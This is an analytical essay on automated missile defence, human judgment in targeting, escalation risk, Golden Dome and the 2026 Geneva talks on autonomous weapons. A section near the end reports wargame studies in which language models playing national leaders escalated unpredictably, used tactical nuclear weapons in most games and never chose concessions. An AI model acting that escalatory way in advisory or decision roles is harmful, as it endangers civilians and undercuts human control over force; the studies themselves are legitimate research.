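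The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Passing the bill would give that phrase the force of law, but as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out, the bill doesn't spell out what such judgement would look like.

The Pentagon is trying to approve drone defences faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September order from Pete Hegseth, the department's head, that lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The order doesn't change the rules for using such weapons. Ten days may be enough to review a gun with a new sight, but it seems short for software that learned to identify drones from data the lawyers have never seen.

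### What the law of war asks of an automatic defence

The law of war, also called humanitarian law, applies whether or not a weapon needs the senior review. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out its main rules on attacks. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the basic principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. The protocol's definition of an attack includes violence used in defence, so the rules apply to an air defence battery even when the other side fired first.

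Distinction means attacking only military targets. A cruise missile flying towards a base is a very clear military target, with nobody aboard. An aircraft might be a bomber, an airliner or a medical flight. Even a bomber's crew may be wounded or trying to surrender, and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are no longer lawful targets. The Red Cross worries that autonomous weapons can't recognise such soldiers, according to NPR reporting cited in *Banner Brief*, a newsletter from Banner and Backbone. This problem doesn't arise with a missile, so the main question is whether the object really is one.

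The rule of distinction mainly protects civilians, so a battery that mistakenly shoots down a friendly fighter usually hasn't broken it. The Pentagon's directive also covers this kind of fratricide. It requires designers to reduce "unintended engagements", which include attacks on any person or object that the operators didn't mean to target.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. In missile defence, much of that harm comes from falling debris. An interception can drop wreckage, burning fuel and sometimes an intact warhead on whatever lies below, and an interceptor that misses may also fall to the ground.

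Suppose an interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying a missile above a town, and the debris from a successful interception would kill 0.5 people on average. If the missile is heading for a hospital where it would kill 20, firing reduces the expected deaths to 4.4:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.4

If the missile is heading for open ground where it would kill 0.1 people on average, firing raises the expected deaths to 0.42:

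0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

The legal test of proportionality differs from this sum because it weighs civilian harm against military advantage, and how to count the civilians whom an interception saves is less obvious. But an automatic defence can't respect proportionality without some estimate of where the missile will land and who is under the interception point. The standard weapon-target assignment formula has no term for debris. A commander could have a debris term added, or forbid automatic fire over the town and engage missiles while they are still over the sea.

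Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. A crew with 10 seconds can't feasibly telephone air traffic control, but its commanders may have had weeks to close the airspace, choose safe directions of fire and repair the friend-or-foe equipment. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) notes that the British Tornado's transponder failed to identify the jet as friendly in 2003. The Patriot crew apparently also lacked equipment that might have prevented the shot. Somebody could have fixed both problems before the battery faced its first target.

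The faster the defence fires, the more of this duty falls on the people who prepare the defence. But none of the three principles requires a person to approve each shot.

### The 2026 conference in Geneva

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, have been discussing since 2014 whether a treaty should add such a requirement. The convention's 128 members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for a review conference, which is held every five years. Every decision needed all of them to agree.

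The chair had proposed two years of negotiations on a legally binding protocol. Some countries rejected the word "negotiate", so the members agreed that a group of government experts would "elaborate" an instrument over the same two years. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible, according to A News, a Turkish broadcaster.

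The United States had wanted a slower process. In a paper dated 4 November, it proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument, according to Newsweek reporting cited by Banner and Backbone. It also argues that automated targeting can reduce civilian casualties by making attacks more accurate. It already treats supervised missile defence as a routine use of autonomy, and a non-binding instrument would leave it free to keep doing so.

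Russia also opposed binding rules. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks over procedure, while the American delegates wanted a text everyone could accept. Press accounts of the conference give no separate Russian view of air defence. If the talks produce nothing binding, Russian defences will remain subject only to existing law.

Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules soon. It is unclear whether some countries belong to this group. NPR counted France and Germany among the countries seeking a strict timetable for a binding agreement, but the Guardian listed both among those that preferred a non-binding one.

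A treaty's effect on missile defence would depend on how it defined autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's definition would cover Patriot's automatic mode, so a treaty that used it and banned all such weapons would force crews to approve every shot at a ballistic missile. States that own such defences would presumably insist on an exception.

The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. An interceptor aimed at missiles would be restricted rather than banned, as long as its users could predict what it would engage. A battery that fires automatically at crewed aircraft is harder to classify, because it would kill the people inside even though its sensors are set to detect a machine.

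Stop Killer Robots, the campaign that published *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, seeks a treaty banning killer robots and new law "to ensure human control over force". Such a law could allow a missile defence system whose commander sets narrow limits beforehand and can stop it. But it would rule out automatic fire in a saturation attack if control means a human decision about each target.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

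A related dispute broke out in the United States early in 2026. The Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's actions against the company in February and March unprecedented and coercive. Anthropic sued the Trump administration in March.

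The June memorandum strengthened the government's position. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum directs officials to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to government policy, and to bar suppliers from disabling important systems without federal approval. The outcome of the lawsuit remains unclear.

The dispute has little immediate effect on interceptors, because Patriot and Aegis use older, rule-based software. It could matter if a language model helped to assign weapons, as in Autenrieb and Ostermann's simulation. "Any lawful use" would include a supervised defence that the directive permits. Anthropic's restriction would apply to that defence only if a weapon with a human on the loop counts as "fully autonomous".

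### Fifty targets in a minute

Several proposed standards could apply to a defence that fires at 50 targets in a minute, or one every 1.2 seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American wording with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply". Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force.

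| Standard | Could the system meet it? |
|---|---|
| A person approves each target | Not with one operator, who could approve six at 10 seconds each. Nine operators could do it if they divided the list perfectly. |
| A person approves a specific group | Yes, if the 50 targets form a recognisable group |
| Five seconds for a human decision | It wouldn't have to, because the proposal excludes time-critical defences |
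| An operator can intervene | Yes, though one person could properly check only about six engagements |
| Appropriate human judgment or oversight | Probably, if commanders set sensible limits and the crew understands the system |
| Clear human responsibility | Yes, if named officers answer for the rules and the airspace |
| The Red Cross's proposed bans | It would probably avoid them against missiles in closed airspace, but less clearly with crewed aircraft nearby |
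| Human control over force | Only if setting limits in advance counts as control |

A system could satisfy the five-second rule without giving the operator five seconds to consider each target. If it started all 50 countdowns together, the operator would have five seconds in total, or a tenth of a second per target. Considering the targets one at a time, for five seconds each, would take more than four minutes. The exclusion for defensive systems avoids this problem, but it also means the rule does not protect an airliner that the defence mistakes for a missile.

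Group approval is more promising. The Pentagon's directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects a specific group of targets, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a general type of target. An operator can therefore stay in the loop by making a single decision to select one formation of 50 drones. A standing rule to fire at anything slow and low in the eastern zone makes the system autonomous, even if it destroys the same 50 drones. The difference matters when another object enters the zone, because the standing rule may allow the system to fire at it, while the operator's approval of the formation does not.

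A defence could also keep human approval for tracks that might have people aboard, as the base's rules did for the southern corridor. One operator taking 10 seconds per track could check six in the minute. The commander would have to decide beforehand whether the system fires at a seventh or holds fire.

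## Does machine-speed defence make escalation more likely?

Escalation means that a conflict becomes more violent or draws in more countries. An automatic defence could contribute to escalation by repeating a mistake before anyone stops it, or by triggering another country's automated forces. Leaders could also come to believe that the defence would let them survive retaliation if they attacked first. This danger exists even if every interceptor hits the right target.

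### A mistake that repeats

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, judges an automated weapon by how much harm it could do before a person corrects it. Suppose a battery mistakes a formation of foreign jets for missiles and fires at a new one every 5 seconds. If the supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice and stop it, the battery will have fired at six jets. If each shot needs approval, and the operator sees what the first shot hit before approving the second, the battery fires at only one jet. Scharre compares this operator to a circuit breaker, because the wait for approval keeps one failure from leading directly to another.

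Scharre credits human involvement with limiting the Patriot accidents of 2003 to isolated shots. He thinks a Patriot that nobody could stop might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. This argument is more convincing for the British Tornado, because the same misidentification could easily have happened again. Scharre thinks the combination of faults behind the F/A-18 loss was too rare to recur.

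A rare error can also happen many times when many batteries run the same software. The Army had 60 Patriot batteries in that war, and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries had millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. If the software made one fatal error in every 10,000 encounters, a million encounters would produce 100 mistaken shots.

Shooting down friendly aircraft is a disaster, but it gives the enemy no reason to escalate. The danger is greater when the aircraft belongs to a rival with whom the country is not yet at war, though a single mistake need not lead to war. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran did not widen its fight with the United States, and about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq. A government can explain one shot as an accident more easily than six shots in half a minute, which would look much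 more like an attack.

Golden Dome's planned orbiting interceptors could make a mistake of this kind far from any battlefield. They would have to hit a missile while its engines are still burning, which leaves perhaps a minute for all human decisions. Satellite launches and missile tests also begin with a burning rocket. If the system shot down a Russian test missile during a crisis, Russia's leaders would have to decide whether the United States had meant to.

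### The "flash war" argument

Some analysts worry about a "flash war", in which two automated forces provoke each other faster than their leaders can follow. The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. According to the first official report, as Scharre recounts it, a program made a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours. High-speed trading programs reacted to the falling price and pushed it down further. Other researchers dispute that account, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. In most explanations, automated trading at least made the fall worse.

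The military version replaces trades with attacks. Suppose two navies face each other in a crisis, and each has computers that answer an attack within 30 seconds. Their leaders need 10 minutes to find out what is happening and confer:

600 seconds ÷ 30 seconds per response = 20 responses

Each side will have responded ten times before anyone in authority has made a decision.

Whether those 20 responses amount to a war depends on their size, and the programmed rules determine whether they grow. If the exchange begins with one missile and each response is 20 percent larger than the last, the twentieth involves about 38 missiles. If each is 20 percent smaller, the exchange soon dies out. In both cases, speed determines how many responses come before leaders can intervene.

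The comparison with markets fails in several ways. When one program sells shares, the price falls, which can cause another program to sell. Interception doesn't create that loop. Suppose Red fires 20 missiles and Blue's defence automatically launches 40 interceptors. They destroy most of the missiles, and the rest hit Blue's base. Nothing is flying towards Red, so Red's defence has nothing to shoot at and the exchange stops. Two countries could leave purely defensive systems on automatic for years without either setting off the other.

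A flash war therefore needs automatic counter-attack. Some of the equipment for this exists, since a radar that tracks an incoming rocket can often calculate where it was launched. If Blue sends that location to a missile unit whose software fires without a human order, Blue's counter-attack becomes Red's next incoming attack. This completes the loop of attack and counter-attack, even though Blue's defence supplied only the launch location.

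Interception can also contribute to the loop less directly. An interceptor that climbs towards the border may show up on the other side's radar and be mistaken for an attack. A defence may also shoot down a crewed aircraft, which gives Red a reason to retaliate. But unless Red has automated that retaliation too, its leaders still decide whether to carry it out.

War also has physical limits that trading lacks. Missiles take minutes to arrive and launchers run empty, whereas a program can buy and sell the same shares all day. But war is more dangerous in other respects, because it lacks the safeguards that markets have. After the 2010 flash crash, exchanges cancelled some trades, and American regulators later expanded the automatic rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast. These halts occurred more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Scharre points out that no outside authority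 can call "time out" in a war, so each military has to build its own halts.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists flash wars among the dangers that other writers foresee. CSIS thinks the balance of AI capabilities between rivals is unlikely to change how much risk of escalation they perceive. That doesn't rule out a flash war, since leaders' software could still surprise them even if they felt no more threatened than before.

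The best-known experiment on this question is a wargame that the American research organisation RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). People played a conventional crisis with forces that included autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were in order to show resolve, so a commander who returns control to people for safety may appear to be backing down. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

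RAND calls the work exploratory, and a single game can show that an outcome is possible but not how likely it is. The players also had forces that could attack, so the result doesn't show what would happen if only the interceptors were automatic.

A more recent game was closer to air defence. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes taking part in a simulated crisis over Taiwan at the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University. The other players included congressional staff and specialists on China. In the game, a defensive system that uses AI causes a military crisis to escalate out of control. The organisers scripted this failure, so the game could test how people respond to it but gives no evidence of how often it would occur.

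### Could a good defence make a first strike thinkable?

Even a defence that never makes a mistake can affect a crisis between nuclear powers. Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first during a confrontation. Nuclear rivals usually refrain from striking first because they fear that enough of the other side's weapons would survive to destroy them in return.

Suppose Red has 400 nuclear warheads. If Blue waits and Red fires them all, a defence that stops 95 percent lets 20 through. If Blue first destroys seven-eighths of Red's force on the ground, Red has 50 left to fire, and the same defence lets through an average of 2.5.

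Striking first cuts the number of warheads that reach Blue to an eighth, with or without the defence. Without it, Blue would still suffer 50 nuclear explosions, which no sane leader would accept. With the defence, striking first would reduce the number from 20 to two or three. Those could still kill millions of people, but a leader who believed that war was coming anyway might choose to strike first, and Red's leaders have to worry that Blue will reason this way.

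The 95 percent figure assumes that Blue has an interceptor for every shot it wants to take. If each interceptor has a 78 percent chance of hitting, firing two at a warhead gives a 95 percent chance of stopping it. Against 400 warheads, Blue needs 800 interceptors. The last column shows the result if Blue has only 200 and launches them in one salvo, spread as evenly as possible.

| Warheads Red can fire | Arrive with no defence | Arrive with two interceptors for each warhead | Arrive if Blue has only 200 interceptors |
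|---|---|---|---|
| 400, if Blue waits | 400 | 20 | 244 |
| 50, if Blue strikes first | 50 | 2.5 | About 0.1 |

With 200 interceptors, Blue can send only one at each of 200 warheads in the full attack, and the other 200 arrive unopposed. Against the weakened attack it can send four at each. A limited defence gives Blue a much stronger reason to strike first than the unlimited one did, because it does little against Red's full force but would work almost perfectly against what was left after a first strike.

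The table also assumes that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently, in which case even the defence with two interceptors per warhead would stop all 50 about 8 percent of the time. But if the failures share a cause, such as a flaw in the software that distinguishes warheads from debris, the defence might work perfectly 95 percent of the time and fail completely the other 5 percent. An average of 2.5 warheads would still get through, but Blue's leader would face a 1 in 20 chance of all 50 arriving. A leader who understood this should be less tempted, especially since nobody can test the defence against a real nuclear attack.

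Decoys weaken the defence further. If each of Red's 50 warheads travels with nine decoys that the defence can't tell apart from warheads, Blue faces 500 objects with 200 interceptors, and on average about 34 warheads get through.

Red's leaders can't count on those weaknesses, because they don't know how well Blue's defence would work. If they want 20 warheads to arrive after losing seven-eighths of their force to a first strike and 95 percent of the rest to interceptors, they need 3,200 instead of 400:

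3,200 × 1/8 × 0.05 = 20

They could instead buy decoys, hide more missiles in submarines, or build weapons that fly around the defence. They might also plan to launch as soon as their sensors report an attack, before Blue can destroy their missiles. Launching on warning is the cheapest of these options but also the most dangerous, because a false alarm could start the war.

### How Russia and China responded to Golden Dome

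Russia and China have made much the same argument about Golden Dome. In a joint statement in May 2025, they called the plan deeply destabilising and accused the United States of ignoring the link between offensive and defensive weapons. China's foreign ministry said later that month that the plan would increase the risk of turning space into a battlefield. Speaking for Russia alone, the Kremlin's spokesman was milder, calling the project a sovereign matter for the United States and saying events would require new talks on strategic stability.

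Both governments have an interest in discouraging an American defence whatever its real effect, and both have missile defences of their own. Russia's weapons programmes are better evidence than its statements. In 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defence, including a glider that manoeuvres on its way to the target and a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia may have wanted some of them anyway, but they show that a rival can respond to a defence by evading it as well as by building more warheads.

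According to El Cronista, the US Congressional Research Service has also raised unanswered questions about how Russia and China are likely to react and about the consequences for arms control.

### What the cost estimates say about the threat

The cost of Golden Dome affects this argument because a defence too expensive to build won't tempt anyone to strike first. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost at $1.2 trillion, more than six times the Pentagon's figure, although the CBO's estimate covers 20 years instead of 10. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that acquisition makes up just over $1 trillion of the CBO's estimate and that interceptors in orbit account for more than half of the total.

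The design that the budget office priced has four layers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it includes several thousand satellites, half a dozen radar and missile sites against intercontinental missiles, and 35 regional sites against cruise and hypersonic missiles. It needs so many satellites because those in low orbits circle the earth, and only a few are close enough to any one launch site at any moment. If one in 100 were in range, a rival that added ten missiles at one site and fired them together could force the United States to add 1,000 interceptors.

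The budget office judges that Russia or China could overwhelm even this system. Its report says the defence "would not be an impenetrable shield", as quoted in Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). If that is right, an American president would have little reason to trust the shield to stop retaliation after a first strike on a large nuclear power. A smaller nuclear power, such as North Korea, has more reason to fear the shield.

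The two estimates describe different systems. The budget office calls its figure "one illustrative approach" rather than the price of a specific proposal, according to AP (2026). General Guetlein told lawmakers that outside groups simply multiply the cost of older systems, as NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports. Outsiders have had trouble checking his claim. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon refused the budget office's requests for briefings.

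The space-based interceptors also remain far from deployment. Twelve contractors have passed a first round of ground tests, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Congress has provided $5.6 billion for this part of the programme, about 1 percent of what the budget office thinks it would cost. But new missiles and submarines take years to build, so Russia and China can't wait to see whether Congress provides the rest. Golden Dome could therefore prompt them to expand their forces even if the United States never finishes it.

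### The case that defence calms a crisis

The opposing argument is that an effective defence reduces the pressure on leaders to retaliate immediately. If 50 conventional missiles hit a city, the government will be under enormous pressure to strike back at once. If a defence stops 95 percent of them, two or three land, and the government can spend a day finding out who fired and why. It may then decide on a limited response, or none.

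Defence also reduces the pressure to attack the enemy's launchers early. Suppose Red has 25 mobile launchers with four conventional missiles each, and Blue knows where ten of the launchers are. Destroying those ten would spare Blue 40 hits if it had no defence, but only two if its defence stopped 95 percent of the missiles. Avoiding two hits is a poor reason to start a war when the crisis might still end peacefully.

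This benefit lasts only as long as the interceptors do. Once Blue's stock runs out, destroying the ten launchers would again prevent 40 hits. American and allied stocks fell quickly in the 2026 Iran war, so a country in that position may face growing pressure to attack launchers just when the fighting is most intense.

A limited defence can make escalation less likely even between nuclear powers. Golden Dome's first stage is meant partly to stop a "decapitation" strike. Leaders who fear being killed or cut off before they can order a response have reason to let subordinates launch nuclear weapons without them, or to launch at the first warning. They have less reason to do either if they are confident they would survive a small surprise attack. A defence that protected only a capital and a few command posts would also do little to shield the rest of the country from retaliation if it struck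 first.

War on the Rocks (2022) notes that AI could also strengthen a country's ability to retaliate. If AI helped Red hide its launchers so that 200 warheads survived Blue's first strike instead of 50, 10 would get through a defence that stops 95 percent of them, instead of 2.5. War on the Rocks adds that AI might help leaders manage escalation during a crisis, but this depends on whether they receive accurate information and have time to use it.

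The main weakness in the case for defence is that protection can make leaders bolder as well as calmer. A government that expects to stop most of the missiles fired in reply may be more willing to bomb its neighbour. Whether interception restrains a country probably depends on what its leaders already wanted to do.

### What happened after recent mass interceptions

Recent wars provide some evidence for both answers. In April 2024 Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of them, and the United States urged Israel to treat that as a victory. Israel waited five days and then struck a single area near Isfahan. Iran played down the damage, and the exchange ended.

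Interception probably made this restraint easier, because a few hundred deaths would have made such a small response politically impossible. But Iran had signalled its attack in advance, American pressure was strong, and neither government wanted a wider war at that point. Any of these could have mattered more than interception.

In October 2024 Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles at Israel. The defence again stopped most of them, though more got through than in April. Israel waited more than three weeks and then attacked Iranian air defences and missile factories. The defence gave Israel's leaders time, which they used to prepare a larger strike.

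In June 2025, after American bombers had hit Iran's nuclear sites, Iran fired 14 missiles at an American base in Qatar. Iran had given notice, the base was mostly empty, and defenders stopped 13 of the missiles. President Trump announced a ceasefire within hours. Both sides seem to have treated the attack as a way to end the fighting, and the successful defence helped because there were no American deaths to avenge.

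In the 2026 war, by contrast, high interception rates didn't stop Iran from attacking or the United States from striking back. In early March the United Arab Emirates reported stopping more than 90 percent of the Iranian drones in a day, but the fighting lasted until a ceasefire in April and later resumed.

Four episodes are too few to isolate the effect of interception. They do contradict the idea that machine-speed defence leads directly to machine-speed war, because Israeli leaders took days or weeks to reply to the 2024 attacks, although their defences had fired within minutes. All four episodes involved conventional weapons, and in each at most one side had nuclear weapons available, so they are much weaker evidence about a crisis between the United States and Russia.

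### When language models play the leaders

Several experiments have put AI systems in the role of political leaders during a simulated crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes one with eight imaginary countries, all controlled by copies of the same language model. On each of 14 simulated days, each country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ran from trade deals to nuclear attack. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack and others with no conflict. Rivera and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and ran each starting situation ten times per model.

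The researchers scored every action, from −2 for calming the situation to 60 for using nuclear weapons. In games that began without a conflict, the average score for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rose from about 10 to 26. Some games also escalated suddenly and unpredictably. All the models tended to build up their armed forces.

The four models that had received safety training rarely launched nuclear attacks. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without that training launched nuclear attacks in about 7 percent of its actions.

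Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They note that different instructions could have made the models more or less aggressive, and the imaginary countries started with conflicting goals. The study also had no human group playing the same game for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) made such a comparison, using 107 national security experts and a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, according to a later summary by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, and small changes in the scenario affected them strongly.

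Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, then tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models at a time played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in all.

Depending on the model, the players used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 64 to 86 percent of their games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, and only one model ever chose it deliberately. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minor concession to surrender. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other backed down only about a quarter of the time.

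GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of Payne's games without a deadline and in every game with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so their storylines may explain part of the difference. Payne also programmed occasional accidents, in which the computer replaced a player's choice with a more violent one. The opponent saw the action but didn't know that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had replaced its less violent choice.

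*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that abstract games between models give limited insight into how real conflicts escalate. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to escalate from academic writing that focuses on how wars escalate rather than how they end, but they didn't test this. League and Dawson (2026) ran a game between two nuclear-armed AI players in a border dispute and conclude in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the cause is still unknown. The cause matters because clearer instructions might fix a model that has misunderstood its task, but not one that has absorbed the wrong lessons in training.

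These experiments test AI as a strategic adviser or a substitute for a leader, not the software that controls interceptors. A program that assigns weapons to incoming missiles has no option to invade, threaten or surrender, and Patriot and Aegis don't use language models to decide when to fire. The results would become relevant to missile defence if a government asked a language model what to do after an interception, particularly if it gave the model a deadline.

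### Keeping defence separate from retaliation

The most direct safeguard against a flash war is to keep automatic interception separate from any weapon that can attack. In the example of the two navies, Blue's network could still calculate where the missiles came from and show an officer the location, but it could not order a strike. The exchange would stop after Red's first attack until a person decided to continue it.

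The drawback of this separation is that some launchers will escape. A mobile launcher can drive away within minutes of firing, so a commander who takes 10 minutes to approve a strike may hit an empty field. This matters less with a good defence, which will stop most of what the launcher fires next. A commander who is running out of interceptors will find the separation much harder to accept.

The rule also has to cover what happens when communications fail. Scharre describes a middle course in which uncrewed vehicles that lose contact with their controllers may use limited force to protect themselves, but may otherwise attack only targets that a person had already approved. This still allows some shooting without a human decision, so two such vehicles could start a small exchange of fire if each mistook the other's self-defence for an attack.

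### Pauses and hotlines

A pause before any counter-attack would work like the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange. If both navies had to wait 10 minutes, none of the 20 automatic responses would happen. The same pause would be disastrous for interception, since missiles keep flying while the defence waits. A commander could instead limit automatic interception in peacetime, for example by requiring approval for every shot after the second unless separate sensors confirm a large attack. That would limit a repeated mistake to two shots, though an attacker who knew the rule might open with a few cheap drones to trigger the approval requirement.

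Countries don't necessarily need an agreement to adopt such rules. In a wargame run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, experts considered safety rules to stop uncrewed ships and aircraft from colliding with Chinese ones. According to Breaking Defense, they concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused or cheated. This reasoning makes sense for accidents, because a country benefits from preventing its own mistakes whatever its rival does. It is less persuasive for a 10-minute pause before counter-attack, because a rival could use the pause to strike again.

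Hotlines let leaders explain a mistake before the other side acts on it. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If an American interceptor destroyed a Russian test missile, the president could call to say that it was an error and that the system was now off. The call would come too late if Russia responded within 30 seconds, so a hotline is useful only if there is a pause long enough for leaders to talk.

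The other side also has to believe the call. A country that had attacked on purpose might also say it was an accident. Evidence that the other side can check, such as a radar that stops transmitting, may be more convincing than a promise. Switching off a radar in a crisis is believable because it leaves the country less able to defend itself, but few commanders would want to take that risk.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

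In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is political, not a treaty, and it doesn't cover the sensors and software that tell leaders whether an attack is under way. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast asked how comforting a human finger on the button is if all that person's information comes from AI.

The outcome of the best-known false alarm of the Cold War depended on that kind of information. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He thought it made no sense to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction instead. He was right, because the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds, which the system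 registered as launches. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

A defence that could reliably stop five missiles would have given Soviet leaders another reason to wait, but it would not have helped if the satellites had reported 500. By Petrov's reasoning, a warning of that size would have looked like a real attack, and only a separate source, such as ground radar, could have shown it was false.
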